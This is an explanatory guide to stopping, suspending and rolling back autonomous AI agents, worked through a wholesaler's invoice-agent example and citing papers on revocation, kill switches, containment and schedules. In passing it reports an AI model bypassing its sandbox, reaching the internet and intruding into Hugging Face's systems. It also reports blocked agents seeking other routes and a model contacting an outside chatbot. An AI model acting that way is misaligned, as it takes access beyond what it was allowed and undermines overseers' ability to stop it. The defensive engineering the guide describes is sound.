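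### Why a narrower limit can take effect late

A service that doesn't check each token with its issuer may still accept one that the supervisor has revoked. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes two remedies, both of which slow the agent down. The service can check every token online, or the issuer can make tokens expire after about five minutes so that agents have to keep renewing them.

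With short-lived tokens, the number of actions an agent can still take is roughly its speed multiplied by the token's remaining life. At one call a minute, the invoice agent could issue about five more payment orders. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that access systems were designed for human users, who make about one request a second. If revoking access took a minute, a person could make about 60 unauthorised requests, while an agent making 50 requests a second could make 3,000. The paper compares four revocation strategies by simulation, so its results don't show how long a real bank takes to stop accepting a token.

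*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, which caps the damage no matter how late the credential is revoked. For the wholesaler, this could be a bank credential that allows only 20 payments.

Revoking a token doesn't guarantee that credentials derived from it have stopped working, or that a service will drop work it has already accepted (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*).

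*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a permission monitor for coding agents that grants temporary access to a file and withdraws it when, for example, the tests pass. PORTICO refused all ten later attempts to reuse such access, while a version without withdrawal allowed all ten. However, a call that PORTICO has already permitted can still take effect after the withdrawal unless the software rechecks the permission immediately before carrying out the call.

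Some products don't recheck a pending action before running it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests of LangChain's approval feature, the owner altered an approval or a record it depended on after the model had requested a change. LangChain still made all 28 of the affected changes. The same study lists a security flaw in OpenClaw, since fixed, that let a queued action run even after the operator had tightened the policy. A supervisor who narrows permissions while a payment is waiting for approval should therefore also reject that payment.

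Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change. In the tests, the separate checking program added less than a millisecond on average to a process of about 50 milliseconds. A gap can remain if one service holds the approvals and another makes the payments, because the first issues a single-use pass that may stay valid until it expires, even after someone withdraws the approval.

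### When a tool disappears

An agent that loses a permission may fail at a task it could otherwise have finished. In one set of runs on real software projects, agents under PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, compared with 42 of 42 when they kept their temporary access. Some agents lost access too early or had no way to get it back, and others didn't ask for it again.

Hiding forbidden actions from the model doesn't clearly reduce how often it attempts them. In one test, PORTICO blocked 67 attempts when it hid these actions and 84 when it left them visible, but in a second test it blocked 48 when they were hidden and 39 when they were visible. No forbidden action went through in either case, so the supervisor's protection comes from refusing the call when the model makes it.

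The agent may also look for another way to do the task. In Ji and colleagues' test, agents edited files because the expected command wasn't available. In an extreme case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, an internal model bypassed its sandbox, reached the internet and exploited vulnerabilities to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company.

A refusal that names a permitted alternative gives the agent another way to continue. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, describe an agent that is reordering a shirt for a user when an advertisement in an email leads it to add diet pills to the cart. Their system blocks the purchase because the product number came from the email, then tells the agent which rule it broke and which records it may choose from. Across four benchmarks, the system cut the success rate of attacks from 30–74% to 0.2–14%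 and raised task success by up to 12.7%. The nine defences they compared it with differ in much more than their messages, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of redirecting the agent.

Plain blocking can also be enough if the guard blocks sparingly. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests tool-using agents against manipulative conversations, found that one guard blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked, and 91.7% of the episodes with a block still ended in the state the test defined as safe. A stricter guard blocked 32.2% of calls. In 101 harmless episodes, it never approved a call the agent was entitled to make, and 100 of those episodes failed.

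The security company Check Point made the most direct comparison between blocking and offering a safe alternative. According to the Finnish news site ETN, it found that the alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and that agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no protection. Check Point has a commercial interest in the result, and it ran the experiment in a research setting.

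In a test by Santos-Grueiro, agents were told beforehand to publish finished code to a test server if they lost approval for the live one. After the service refused them access to the live server, agents using GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the test server in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other.

The wholesaler can easily do the same. When the harness refuses a payment to a Swedish supplier, it can return a message with an instruction for the agent to put the invoice on a list for the head of accounts payable and continue with the next invoice.

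## What else must be stopped besides the agent itself?

Suppose the head of accounts payable finds the kronor error at one in the morning and kills the invoice agent's process on the company's server. The agent makes no more tool calls, but four kinds of work can continue without it:

- **Sub-agents.** The correspondence sub-agent has its own process, perhaps on another machine, and keeps writing to suppliers about the wrong amounts.
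- **Jobs on other machines.** A program that the agent started on a reporting server is still building a cash forecast from the wrong figures.
- **Accepted requests.** The bank still has forty orders in its batch, and the mail service is working through a queue of messages.
- **Instructions to other agents.** One supplier uses its own agent for billing. The invoice agent has asked it to reissue an invoice, and the wholesaler has no means of killing it.

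Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system in which the main screen acknowledges the order to stop while a delegated agent keeps changing shipments through a separate service. A false confirmation like this is worse than none because the operator has no reason to check whether anything is still running.

### Places to stop the work

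*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contrasts AI agents with an escalator, which has one button that stops everything. Many parties share control of an agent, and stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Where someone could have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly technical capacity, not legal authority.

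The wholesaler's supervisor could stop work at seven places, but the company controls only some of them.

| Place | Who controls it | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The wholesaler | The agent's own loop | Sub-agents, jobs on other machines, accepted requests |
| The model's output, through a filter | The AI company or the harness's developer | One reply or tool call | The loop, since the model gets another turn |
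| Tool interfaces | The wholesaler or the tool's vendor | New calls through that tool | Calls by another route, calls already accepted |
| Credentials | The wholesaler and each outside service | New access, once the services stop accepting the old tokens | Requests already accepted |
| The network connection | The wholesaler or its cloud provider | New traffic to and from that machine | Local work, agents on other machines, outside services |
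| The model servers | The AI company, or the wholesaler if it runs its own model | All further model output | Ordinary programs, tool calls the model has already requested |
| The receiving service | The bank, the mail provider or a supplier | The particular order or message | Everything else |

IT Brew points out that when an agent is part of purchased software, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT has the authority to stop it. One executive it quotes advises companies to list all their agents and divide them into small groups that they can manage separately. Without such a list, the supervisor may not know that the reporting job exists.

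In an emergency, it makes sense to act in several places at once. Eurasia Review reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test in July 2026, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

### Cutting off the network and the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will later replace. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately. It warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough. Organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and cut communication between the agents and the infrastructure running their models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the agency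 advises keeping the agents, their supporting infrastructure and the model servers separate where possible.

Cutting the network can leave a payment order in an unknown state, and it prevents the agent from withdrawing the forty orders in the batch. The supervisor therefore needs their own access to the bank from another machine.

Cutting off the model leaves the network available for repairs. OpenAI introduced a system of this kind, Control Room, in November 2026 for its research work. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

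1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code obtains an identifier from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this identifier to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If someone has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses the request and all later ones.

The model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the stop order, because the system briefly stores earlier permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. OpenAI put the control at the model servers because its research code is scattered and changes often, while the servers run a few uniform programs. The control cuts off the model without any action by the job, though CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's process may keep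 running without the model.

The 35 seconds don't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring caught a research model contacting an outside chatbot, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The expected automatic stop didn't happen, staff were unsure whether it should have, and someone shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room fixes the mechanical part of that failure. OpenAI has a separate rule for the decision, according to Gulf News. Responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

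A customer such as the wholesaler can do something similar by revoking the key its agents use to call the model. This stops every agent that uses the key, including sub-agents, unless the developer has set the harness to switch to another AI company's model when calls to the first one fail.

The NCSC also asks organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to attribute, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why this is useful. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged its agents' activity, but according to *Airlock* the significance of the alert wasn't apparent and the run continued. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion but didn't know who was behind it, so it didn't know whom to ask to shut the agents down. Perez reports that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

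### What a cancellation promises

When an agent has passed work to another program, the supervisor can send a cancellation. *Airlock* compares what seven frameworks and protocols offer, based on their official documentation and released software. Agents use the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to give each other tasks and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect to tools and data.

| Framework or protocol | What the operator can cancel | What happens to work under way |
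|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | One task at a time | The receiver attempts to cancel, "but success is not guaranteed" |
| MCP, July 2026 version | A request or a task | The receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work" |
| LangGraph | One run or many | The run's worker stops, but a tool call may have started |
| AutoGen | A run, or the whole runtime | Some tools stop, others finish, as does the current message |
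| CrewAI | Nothing, though runs have time and step limits | It continues |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A run, immediately or after the current turn | Some tools stop at their next pause, others finish |
| Semantic Kernel | A group of cooperating agents (experimental) | Agents that have already received a message continue |

In both protocols, then, cancelling is a request. This is partly unavoidable, because the receiver may have finished the work or passed it on before the cancellation arrives, but the sender needs to know which of these happened. If a supplier's agent replies "cancelled", the wholesaler still has reason to check for a new invoice, because the reply doesn't prove that none will arrive.

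A2A also has no command to cancel all tasks at once. The operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them individually. If the invoice agent has five tasks on each of three suppliers' servers, the operator has to send fifteen cancellations, and will miss any task that starts after they make the list. The operator should block new tasks before making the list, and list the tasks again after cancelling them.

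How far a stop can reach depends on who governs the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. One organisation may govern every agent, as the wholesaler does with its sub-agents. Several organisations may share an environment with agreed rules, such as a purchasing platform, and those rules could require members to honour cancellations. On the open internet there is no central authority, so the wholesaler can only request a cancellation.

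### Stopping a whole family of agents

Within one company, the supervisor can do more than ask, but the order of the steps matters. If they stop the main agent first, its sub-agents become orphans, which keep working with no parent to report to. If they stop the sub-agents first, the main agent may treat this as a fault and start replacements. Recursive shutdown, which stops an agent together with all its descendants, avoids both problems if it proceeds like this:

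1. The harness refuses to start any new sub-agent in the family.
2. It stops the main agent and then follows its record of which agent started which, stopping every descendant.
3. It searches for survivors and repeats the second step until it finds none.

The harness has to keep the record of sub-agents itself, because the agent's own account of them may disappear when the software condenses its context. EdgeCitadel, the software *Airlock* runs on, logs and queues each new task in a single all-or-nothing step, so no task starts without a record.

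Recursive shutdown can't reach a sub-agent on a machine that has lost its connection. A lease covers this case by permitting the sub-agent to run for a limited time, after which it stops unless the harness renews the lease. As with short-lived tokens, the time left limits what an orphaned sub-agent can still do.

Twelve orphans with ten-minute leases, each making one call a minute, could make up to 120 more calls. One-minute leases would cut this to 12, but a network fault of just over a minute would then stop healthy sub-agents. The main agent also can't renew leases during a long approval wait if it saves its state and shuts down for the five hours until the supervisor wakes. Either the harness must renew them, or the sub-agents must save their state and shut down too.

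The program that enforces a lease must run on the same machine as the sub-agent but outside its control. EdgeCitadel runs such a program on every machine to end tasks that exceed their lease, deadline or quota. In tests with tasks that overran their leases or exceeded their authority, the program detected the problem in 35 of 36 runs, typically within about 0.2 seconds.

A cap on the number of sub-agents limits how many can become orphans in the first place. If each agent may start *b* others, down to *d* levels below the main agent, the family can grow to:

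*1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ*

If each agent starts three sub-agents, two levels of sub-agents bring the total to 13 agents, including the original, and four levels bring it to 121. A single cap on the total is safer than a limit per agent, because an agent that has reached its own limit can have a sub-agent start more.

### Stopping only what an error has reached

The matching sub-agent misread the currency, and the main agent and the correspondence sub-agent have already read its results, so stopping only the matching sub-agent does too little. But a complete shutdown would hold up the euro invoices too.

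*Airlock* is a system for finding a middle course. It records which agent read which output, and when an alert identifies a faulty output, it traces where that output went. Let *X₀* be the set of outputs and agents named in the alert. Anything else, *v*, counts as tainted if it used something tainted, *u*, after *u* became tainted:

*v is tainted if v ∈ X₀, or if some tainted u fed into v and t(u became tainted) ≤ t(v used u)*

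If the matching sub-agent first misread a currency at 10:15, the correspondence sub-agent isn't tainted by a matching result it read at 10:05, but it is tainted by one it read at 10:30, even if that result happens to be right. The method tracks exposure to bad data and can't show whether the data influenced anything.

*Airlock* can then respond in two ways. Full quarantine pauses every tainted agent, takes away its ability to act on the outside world, and holds its outputs and pending actions. The optimised cut looks for the cheapest combination of pauses, holds and revocations that leaves no path from the tainted work to any protected action, such as a payment. "Cheapest" means the least estimated disruption to healthy work. The software counts on a switch only if it can act in time:

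*current time + 0.05 seconds + delay at that machine < earliest time of the action*

Most tests assumed a delay of 0.4 seconds, so the software wouldn't rely on a switch to stop a payment due in less than 0.45 seconds.

Agents keep working while the software calculates the optimised cut, so the software first imposes temporary holds. Once every machine has confirmed the holds and sent its records up to that moment, the software checks that no path remains, and only then releases the holds it doesn't need. The paper proves that no tainted protected action can happen after that check succeeds, if the alert named the true sources and every action passes through the system's gateways.

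The main comparison used scripted stand-ins for AI models, mostly in teams of seven agents on three sites. A run counts as safe if no tainted protected action happened after the alert. The last column shows the median share of healthy work at risk that survived without being redone.

| Method | Safe runs | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
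| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint and re-run | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| *Airlock*, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| *Airlock*, optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

LangGraph's checkpoint method eventually completed the work, but it repeated 111 tasks and 25 external actions. The difference between the two *Airlock* methods in this comparison could easily be due to chance. When faulty agents kept starting new tasks and taking undeclared actions at the highest rate tested, the optimised cut preserved all the healthy work, while full quarantine preserved 54%.

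In another test, agents using real models and real lamps prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar. The researchers had corrupted one booking, and the model that read it accepted it every time. In 20 runs without containment, covering every model set-up except those with Qwen 3.8, the agents carried out 75 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. With either *Airlock* method, they carried out none. When the main planning agent had read the bad booking, full quarantine left all six of a user's questions unanswered, while the optimised cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

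The optimised cut protects only what someone has marked for protection. In a simulated household service, the alert came after a bad schedule had entered the assistant's memory. The cut blocked every further wrong lamp command but let through about 33 tainted answers per run, because nobody had marked answers as protected. If the wholesaler protected payments but not emails, the cut would likewise let tainted emails through.

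The good results also depend on an accurate alert. In 36 runs, the alert identified only a symptom, and the software started containment from there. It failed in all nine runs where a corrupted main plan had fed several branches. Larger systems are also a problem because a single program collects all the records. With 63 agents, records arrived tens of seconds late and only one of 22 runs was safe, although the software never wrongly reported that it had contained the error. The design also assumes that agents don't try to evade it.

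Full quarantine looks like the better choice for a team as small as the wholesaler's. It was just as safe in these tests, needed less than half as many control messages, and doesn't require anyone to predict which outputs need protection.

### A stand-down drill

A company can test its stop controls by running a drill. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill as a check that an agent told to stop has lost access to systems and stopped all activity. It calls for testing agents as a team, since tests of single agents can miss what they do together. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky suggests giving a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, withdrawing its permission halfway through, and independently checking the queued actions, credentials, delegated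 tasks and logs.

At the wholesaler, the drill could go like this:

1. The company sets up a copy of its systems with a dummy bank and dummy suppliers, and starts the invoice agent with both sub-agents.
2. The drill's organiser waits until a payment is pending, an email is in the queue, a sub-agent is in the middle of a task, and a dummy supplier's agent has accepted a request.
3. The head of accounts payable gives the order to stop, using only what they would have at home at night.
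4. Someone else tries every agent's old credentials at the bank, the ledger and the mailbox. All of them should fail.
5. That person then looks for activity in the records of the bank, the mail service and the AI company, without relying on the agent's own dashboard.
6. They repeat both checks after the longest lease, token or retry delay has run out, in case a sleeping job wakes up.
7. They note how long after the order the last side effect happened.

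Supervisors need to check separately whether an agent still has access and whether it is still active. After losing access, it may still be running up costs and looking for another way in. Its credentials may also still work after it has stopped acting.

The drill is also worth repeating after a real emergency stop. In voluntary practices published in October 2026, three US agencies tell operators to confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies wrote the practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, but the check is just as useful to a wholesaler. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to begin autonomous work during office hours and extend it to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. For the invoice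 agent, that would mean passing the drill in the daytime before its first run at 10 p.m.

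## How are future runs suspended?

Even if the head of accounts payable stops everything at one in the morning, the scheduler will start the invoice agent again at ten that evening, with the same currency error. To prevent this, they also have to suspend the schedule and anything else that can start the agent.

### What starts an agent when nobody is there

| Trigger | Example at the wholesaler | What turns it off |
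|---|---|---|
| Timetable | The scheduler starts a run at 10 p.m. | Suspending the schedule |
| Event | An email marked "urgent" starts a run | Pausing the event trigger |
| Retry | Software restarts a run that has crashed | Cancelling the job as well as killing its process |
| Queue | Tuesday's run waits for Monday's to finish | Emptying the queue |
| Periodic wake-up | The agent wakes every half hour and looks for work | Disabling the wake-ups |

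An agent can have several triggers at once. According to Anthropic, a cloud task in Claude Code can run on a schedule, after an event on GitHub, or whenever another program sends a request with the right token. To remove the token trigger, the user has to delete the token.

ChatGPT's tasks can start when an email arrives. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists a limit of 30 runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's event-triggered tasks. Such a cap is useful because an agent that writes emails can trigger itself. If the invoice agent writes to a supplier who is on holiday, the automatic reply may start another run, and the agent may write again.

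OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes an agent that wakes every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, and reads a checklist. These wake-ups are easy to overlook because the chat history hides those at which the agent found nothing to do. Supervisors can turn them off by setting the interval to zero. If they only delete the checklist, the agent still wakes and the model decides what to do.

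In Claude Code, the model can set its next wake-up for between a minute and an hour ahead. If it neither sets one nor ends the loop, the software schedules one for about 20 minutes later, according to Anthropic. The loop ends if the model again sets nothing.

### Why a run and its schedule need separate commands

Suspending a schedule usually leaves the current run alone. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software on groups of machines, and its *CronJob* documentation says that suspending a timed job doesn't affect runs that have already started. Temporal's *Schedule* and Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* describe the same behaviour. So if the supervisor suspends the schedule at one in the morning, that night's run can still order payments. Deleting a schedule in Temporal doesn't stop its current run either.

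Stopping a run without suspending its schedule can make the next run start sooner. Suppose Monday's run is still waiting for an approval on Tuesday evening, and Tuesday's run is queued behind it. Under Temporal's "BufferOne" setting, Tuesday's run starts as soon as Monday's ends or is killed. Kubernetes can do much the same when it is set to forbid overlapping runs. It's safer to suspend the schedule first, then stop the run and check that nothing has started in its place.

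Automatic safeguards don't necessarily prevent further runs after someone stops one. Temporal can pause a schedule after a run fails or times out, but not after someone cancels or terminates a run. The sample Kubernetes configuration tells the system to restart a program that fails, and a killed process counts as a failure.

Temporal counts a paused run as still running, so by default the schedule skips every later run until someone resumes or ends the paused one. Under "AllowAll", the next run starts alongside the paused one. Under "TerminateOther", the next scheduled start ends the paused run, which is a problem if the supervisor paused it to investigate. Temporal recommends pausing the schedule too.

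In both Temporal and Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, someone can still start a run by hand while the schedule is suspended. This is useful for testing a repair, but a colleague who notices unpaid invoices could also start the faulty agent.

### Skip, run once or catch up

When a schedule resumes, the scheduler can skip the missed runs, run once to make up for them, or run them all. Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* describes a programming agent that, if its app was closed, runs once for the most recent missed time. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes wake-ups for its Hermes Agent that can be paused. Their timer restarts when they resume, so that no missed run starts immediately.

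| System | Why runs didn't start | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes 1.36 | Someone suspended the schedule | A run starts at once, unless a starting deadline has passed |
| Temporal | Someone paused the schedule | No run until the next scheduled time, unless someone requests the missed ones |
| Temporal | The service was down | Missed runs start if they are less than a year late, subject to the overlap setting |
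| Claude Managed Agents | Someone paused the schedule | No run until the next scheduled time |
| Claude desktop app | The computer was asleep or the app was closed | One run, if the agent missed any in the last seven days |
| Snowflake Cortex Code | The computer was asleep or the app was closed | One run |
| Hermes Agent | Someone paused the wake-ups | No run until a full interval has passed |

The Kubernetes documentation is unclear about what happens to runs missed during a suspension. It warns that "missed Jobs" start immediately when someone lifts the suspension, but in an example on the same page, three missed times lead to one job. Five missed nights would probably produce one run. With a one-hour starting deadline, Kubernetes would skip even that run if it were more than an hour late.

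As the table shows, turning something off differs from suspending it. A supervisor who closes the Claude desktop app to keep a task from running may get a catch-up run on reopening it. OpenAI's *Automations* says that Codex automations tied to a project also need the app to be running, but closing an app is a poor substitute for pausing the task.

Documentation for Cadence, another workflow engine, suggests asking whether each scheduled time window matters on its own. One backup after five missed nights may be enough, while five missed daily reports may require five runs. For invoices, the number of runs needed depends on which invoices each run picks up.

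Suppose 20 invoices arrive every afternoon. The supervisor suspends the schedule at noon on the 1st and lifts the suspension at noon on the 6th. By then the agent has missed five runs, and 100 invoices are waiting. Another 20 arrive that afternoon, before the regular 10 p.m. run.

| Rule | Runs by the morning of the 7th | If each run takes every unpaid invoice | If each run takes only its own day's invoices |
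|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 1 | Pays all 120 | Pays 20, leaves 100 |
| Run once | 2 | Pays all 120 | Pays 40, leaves 80 |
| Catch up, one run after another | 6 | Pays all 120 | Pays all 120 |
| Catch up, all runs at once | 6 | Pays all 120, with up to 400 duplicate payments | Pays all 120 |

The duplicates arise because five runs start at noon and may all read the same list of 100 unpaid invoices before any updates the ledger. They could then issue 500 payment orders. An idempotency key based on the invoice number would prevent this if the bank recognised such keys. Temporal's backfill command supports both kinds of catch-up. Its "BufferAll" setting starts the runs one after another, and "AllowAll" lets them overlap.

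Manual payments can cause duplicates under every rule. If colleagues paid ten urgent invoices by hand during the suspension without entering the payments in the ledger, a run that takes every invoice listed as unpaid will pay them again. With five simultaneous runs, there could be as many as 410 duplicates.

Catching up also affects spending limits. A payment cap based on a normal night may stop a run that has 120 invoices to pay. A cap that applies to each run separately can allow too much spending, because five catch-up runs get five allowances. Anthropic's budget for the cost of running a scheduled agent applies to each run, so a $20 cap allows each run to spend about $20.

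For the wholesaler, the best approach is probably to skip the missed runs, have someone compare the ledger with the bank statement, and then have the next run process every unpaid invoice. That way, the agent misses no invoices and the supervisor has only one run to check.

### Schedules that expire

In Claude Code, recurring tasks created within a session expire after seven days unless the user recreates them. Anthropic says this limits how long a forgotten loop can run. An expiring task runs one last time before it deletes itself, so supervisors can't rely on expiry to stop a faulty task from running again.

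Other products have looser limits. ChatGPT may automatically pause inactive tasks, and its monitoring tasks can stop when they meet a condition the user has set. Temporal lets the operator set an end date or a maximum number of runs, after which it eventually deletes the schedule. Manual starts and backfills don't count towards that maximum. Claude Code's cloud tasks turn off after 72 hours without a working GitHub connection, which stops only some abandoned tasks.

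Claude Tag lets teams give Claude recurring work, called routines, in a chat channel. Anthropic's *Set up routines* explains that a routine stops if someone removes its creator from the channel, but continues if the creator leaves the organisation.

Expiry works like the leases that limit orphaned sub-agents, but a person should renew the schedule, because an agent that can create schedules could otherwise recreate its own. However, useful work may stop if nobody remembers to renew it. A seven-day limit would be a nuisance for the invoice agent, whereas a 90-day limit, with a reminder a week before it ends, would require about four renewals a year.

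### What the next run inherits

Suspending a schedule doesn't clear what the agent has stored. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on what they stored earlier, including memories, permissions, credentials, unfinished tasks and the conditions that trigger a run. It finds that research has focused more on accumulating and retrieving this information than on governing, repairing or giving it up.

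Suppose that on the night of the error, the invoice agent saved a note that a Swedish supplier bills in euros. During the suspension a developer fixes the currency conversion, but the next run reads the note and makes the same mistake. Ding and colleagues propose six properties to examine in any stored item:

- **Authority:** what permits it to influence an action.
- **Scope:** which users, tasks or periods it applies to.
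- **Mutability:** whether anyone can revise or replace it.
- **Provenance:** where it came from, and when.
- **Recoverability:** whether someone can reverse what followed from it.
- **Actionability:** whether it is evidence, a preference, a rule or a command.

The supplier note came from a faulty run and is at most evidence, so it shouldn't override the currency printed on an invoice. Someone needs to find and correct the note before the agent runs again.

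A fix to an agent may also fail to reach its scheduled runs. In Claude Managed Agents, a schedule keeps using the same version of its agent after a developer changes the agent, so the next run will use the old instructions unless the developer moves the schedule to the new version.

A suspended task usually keeps its permissions too. The Claude desktop app saves a task's "always allow" approvals, which Anthropic says users can review and revoke on the task's page. Claude Code's cloud tasks include all of the user's connected services by default, and the agent can both read from and write to them. Revoking the invoice agent's bank credential during the suspension provides a second barrier if someone overlooks a trigger.

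The agent may have scheduled future runs itself. A task in the Claude desktop app can change its own schedule or instructions, although the user has to approve each change. OpenClaw's wake-up checklist is an ordinary file that the agent can edit when told to, so an instruction it added last week may affect every later wake-up. Claude Code restores most unexpired tasks when someone resumes an old session, which means a supervisor who reopens the session to investigate a problem may reactivate the task that caused it.

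A product can create schedules that neither the supervisor nor the agent set up. According to OpenAI, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update that the user did not request.

### Finding and checking what will run

Each product lists only its own schedules, so a company that uses several needs a combined list. ChatGPT has a page of scheduled tasks. In Claude Tag, anyone in the channel can ask which routines exist, edit them or disable them. That helps in an emergency, but a colleague can also change a routine while the supervisor is investigating it.

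Temporal has commands that list all schedules, show one schedule's past and future runs, and record the reason for a pause. Its update command replaces the whole configuration and resets anything the operator leaves out, so changing only the start time of a paused schedule may reactivate it.

Claude Managed Agents shows up to five upcoming start times even for a paused schedule, so a supervisor has to check the schedule's status to know whether it is active. Anthropic explains that these are the times runs would start if someone unpaused the schedule. The service also records every attempt to start a run, including failed ones.

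Run records don't always show whether an agent completed its work. Claude Code marks a cloud task "Succeeded" if its session ended without a reported failure, even if the agent couldn't finish the task. A supervisor can check the bank's records to see what the agent paid.

At the wholesaler, the supervisor could suspend and restart the agent like this:

1. Suspend the timetable, event triggers and wake-ups, then stop the current run and any queued ones. Record the reason where colleagues will see it.
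2. After ten that evening, check the scheduler and the bank for new activity.
3. Before restarting, compare the ledger with the bank statement, and check the agent's memory, version, approvals and self-made schedules.
4. Make sure the scheduler will skip the missed runs. In Kubernetes, this means setting a starting deadline before lifting the suspension.
5. With the schedule still suspended, start one run by hand during office hours, with a low payment limit.
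6. Check the resulting orders before the bank settles them, and lift the suspension only if they are right.

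## What can be undone afterwards, and for how long?

Suspending the schedule keeps the invoice agent from making new mistakes, but it doesn't repair the ones it made on earlier nights. Repairing those requires a rollback, and how much a rollback can restore depends on what the agent changed and how long ago.

### Memory, files and the outside world

A supervisor may have three different things to roll back:

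- **The agent's context and memory:** the record of the run, and any notes the agent saved for later runs.
- **Files and software environments:** documents, code, databases and settings on machines the company controls.
- **Effects in outside systems:** payments, emails, bookings and anything else another organisation has already received.

Saved notes are harder to restore than context, since the agent may have written other notes based on them. If it condensed its mistaken note about the Swedish supplier's currency into a summary, deleting the original note leaves the error in the summary. Ding and colleagues found that current methods of forgetting usually change one copy of a memory and leave the copies derived from it unchanged.

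Researchers have paid little attention to rollback. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 offer any form of rollback. That figure includes correcting a stored fact and compensating for a half-finished workflow, as well as reversing an effect in an outside system, which is rarer still. The survey covers research, so it doesn't show how many commercial products offer rollback.

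Ding and colleagues want every action to keep a link to the stored information it was based on. Someone who discovers a bad note could then list the payments it influenced, instead of checking every payment made since the agent wrote the note.

### Snapshots, inverse actions and compensation

A snapshot is a copy of the state at one moment. Restoring it requires no knowledge of what the agent did, but overwrites everything anyone has done since. An inverse action, such as writing the old value back into a ledger entry, reverses one change and leaves later work alone. Compensation is for changes that have no exact inverse.

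Compensation in software goes back to the 1987 saga method, a remedy for database transactions that ran so long that they held up other users. The programmer splits the transaction into steps, *T₁* to *Tₙ*, each of which takes effect at once, and writes a compensating action for each, *C₁* to *Cₙ*. If the saga fails after *j* steps, the system compensates for them in reverse:

*T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁*

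At the wholesaler, *T₁* could be approving an invoice in the ledger, *T₂* adding the payment order to the batch, and *T₃* emailing the supplier. To undo all three in reverse order, the system would send the supplier a correction, withdraw the payment order and set the invoice back to "open". In an emergency, a different order is sometimes better. At ten to five in the morning, the supervisor should withdraw the payment first, because the bank is about to settle it and the email can wait. The correction will also be more accurate once the bank has confirmed the withdrawal.

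Sagas have two weaknesses that matter for agents. Each step takes effect immediately, so a colleague or another agent may act on it before the compensation runs. Compensations can also fail, for example if the bank rejects the withdrawal, so the harness has to record which ones succeeded and pass the rest to a person.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that adapt the idea to agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions, which a separate undo agent can reverse.

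POLAR checks whether an action can be reversed before allowing it. A person lists how each tool's effects can be reversed, and the software scores each proposed sequence of actions from 0 to 1. The sequence gets the score of its least reversible step, so one irreversible step brings it to zero, and the software refuses any sequence that scores below 0.8. In simulated customer-service tasks, this improved average results in only eight of 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but five of the six did worse on retail tasks. The task scores don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented. The rule would suit the invoice agent badly because its job is to make payments, which are irreversible once settled.

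### What Claude Code can rewind

Claude Code copies files before it edits them, and each prompt from the user creates a checkpoint. The user can later restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring the files deletes those the agent created and returns those it edited to their earlier contents. Anthropic documents several limits:

| Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session | The user can't restore files to most older points |
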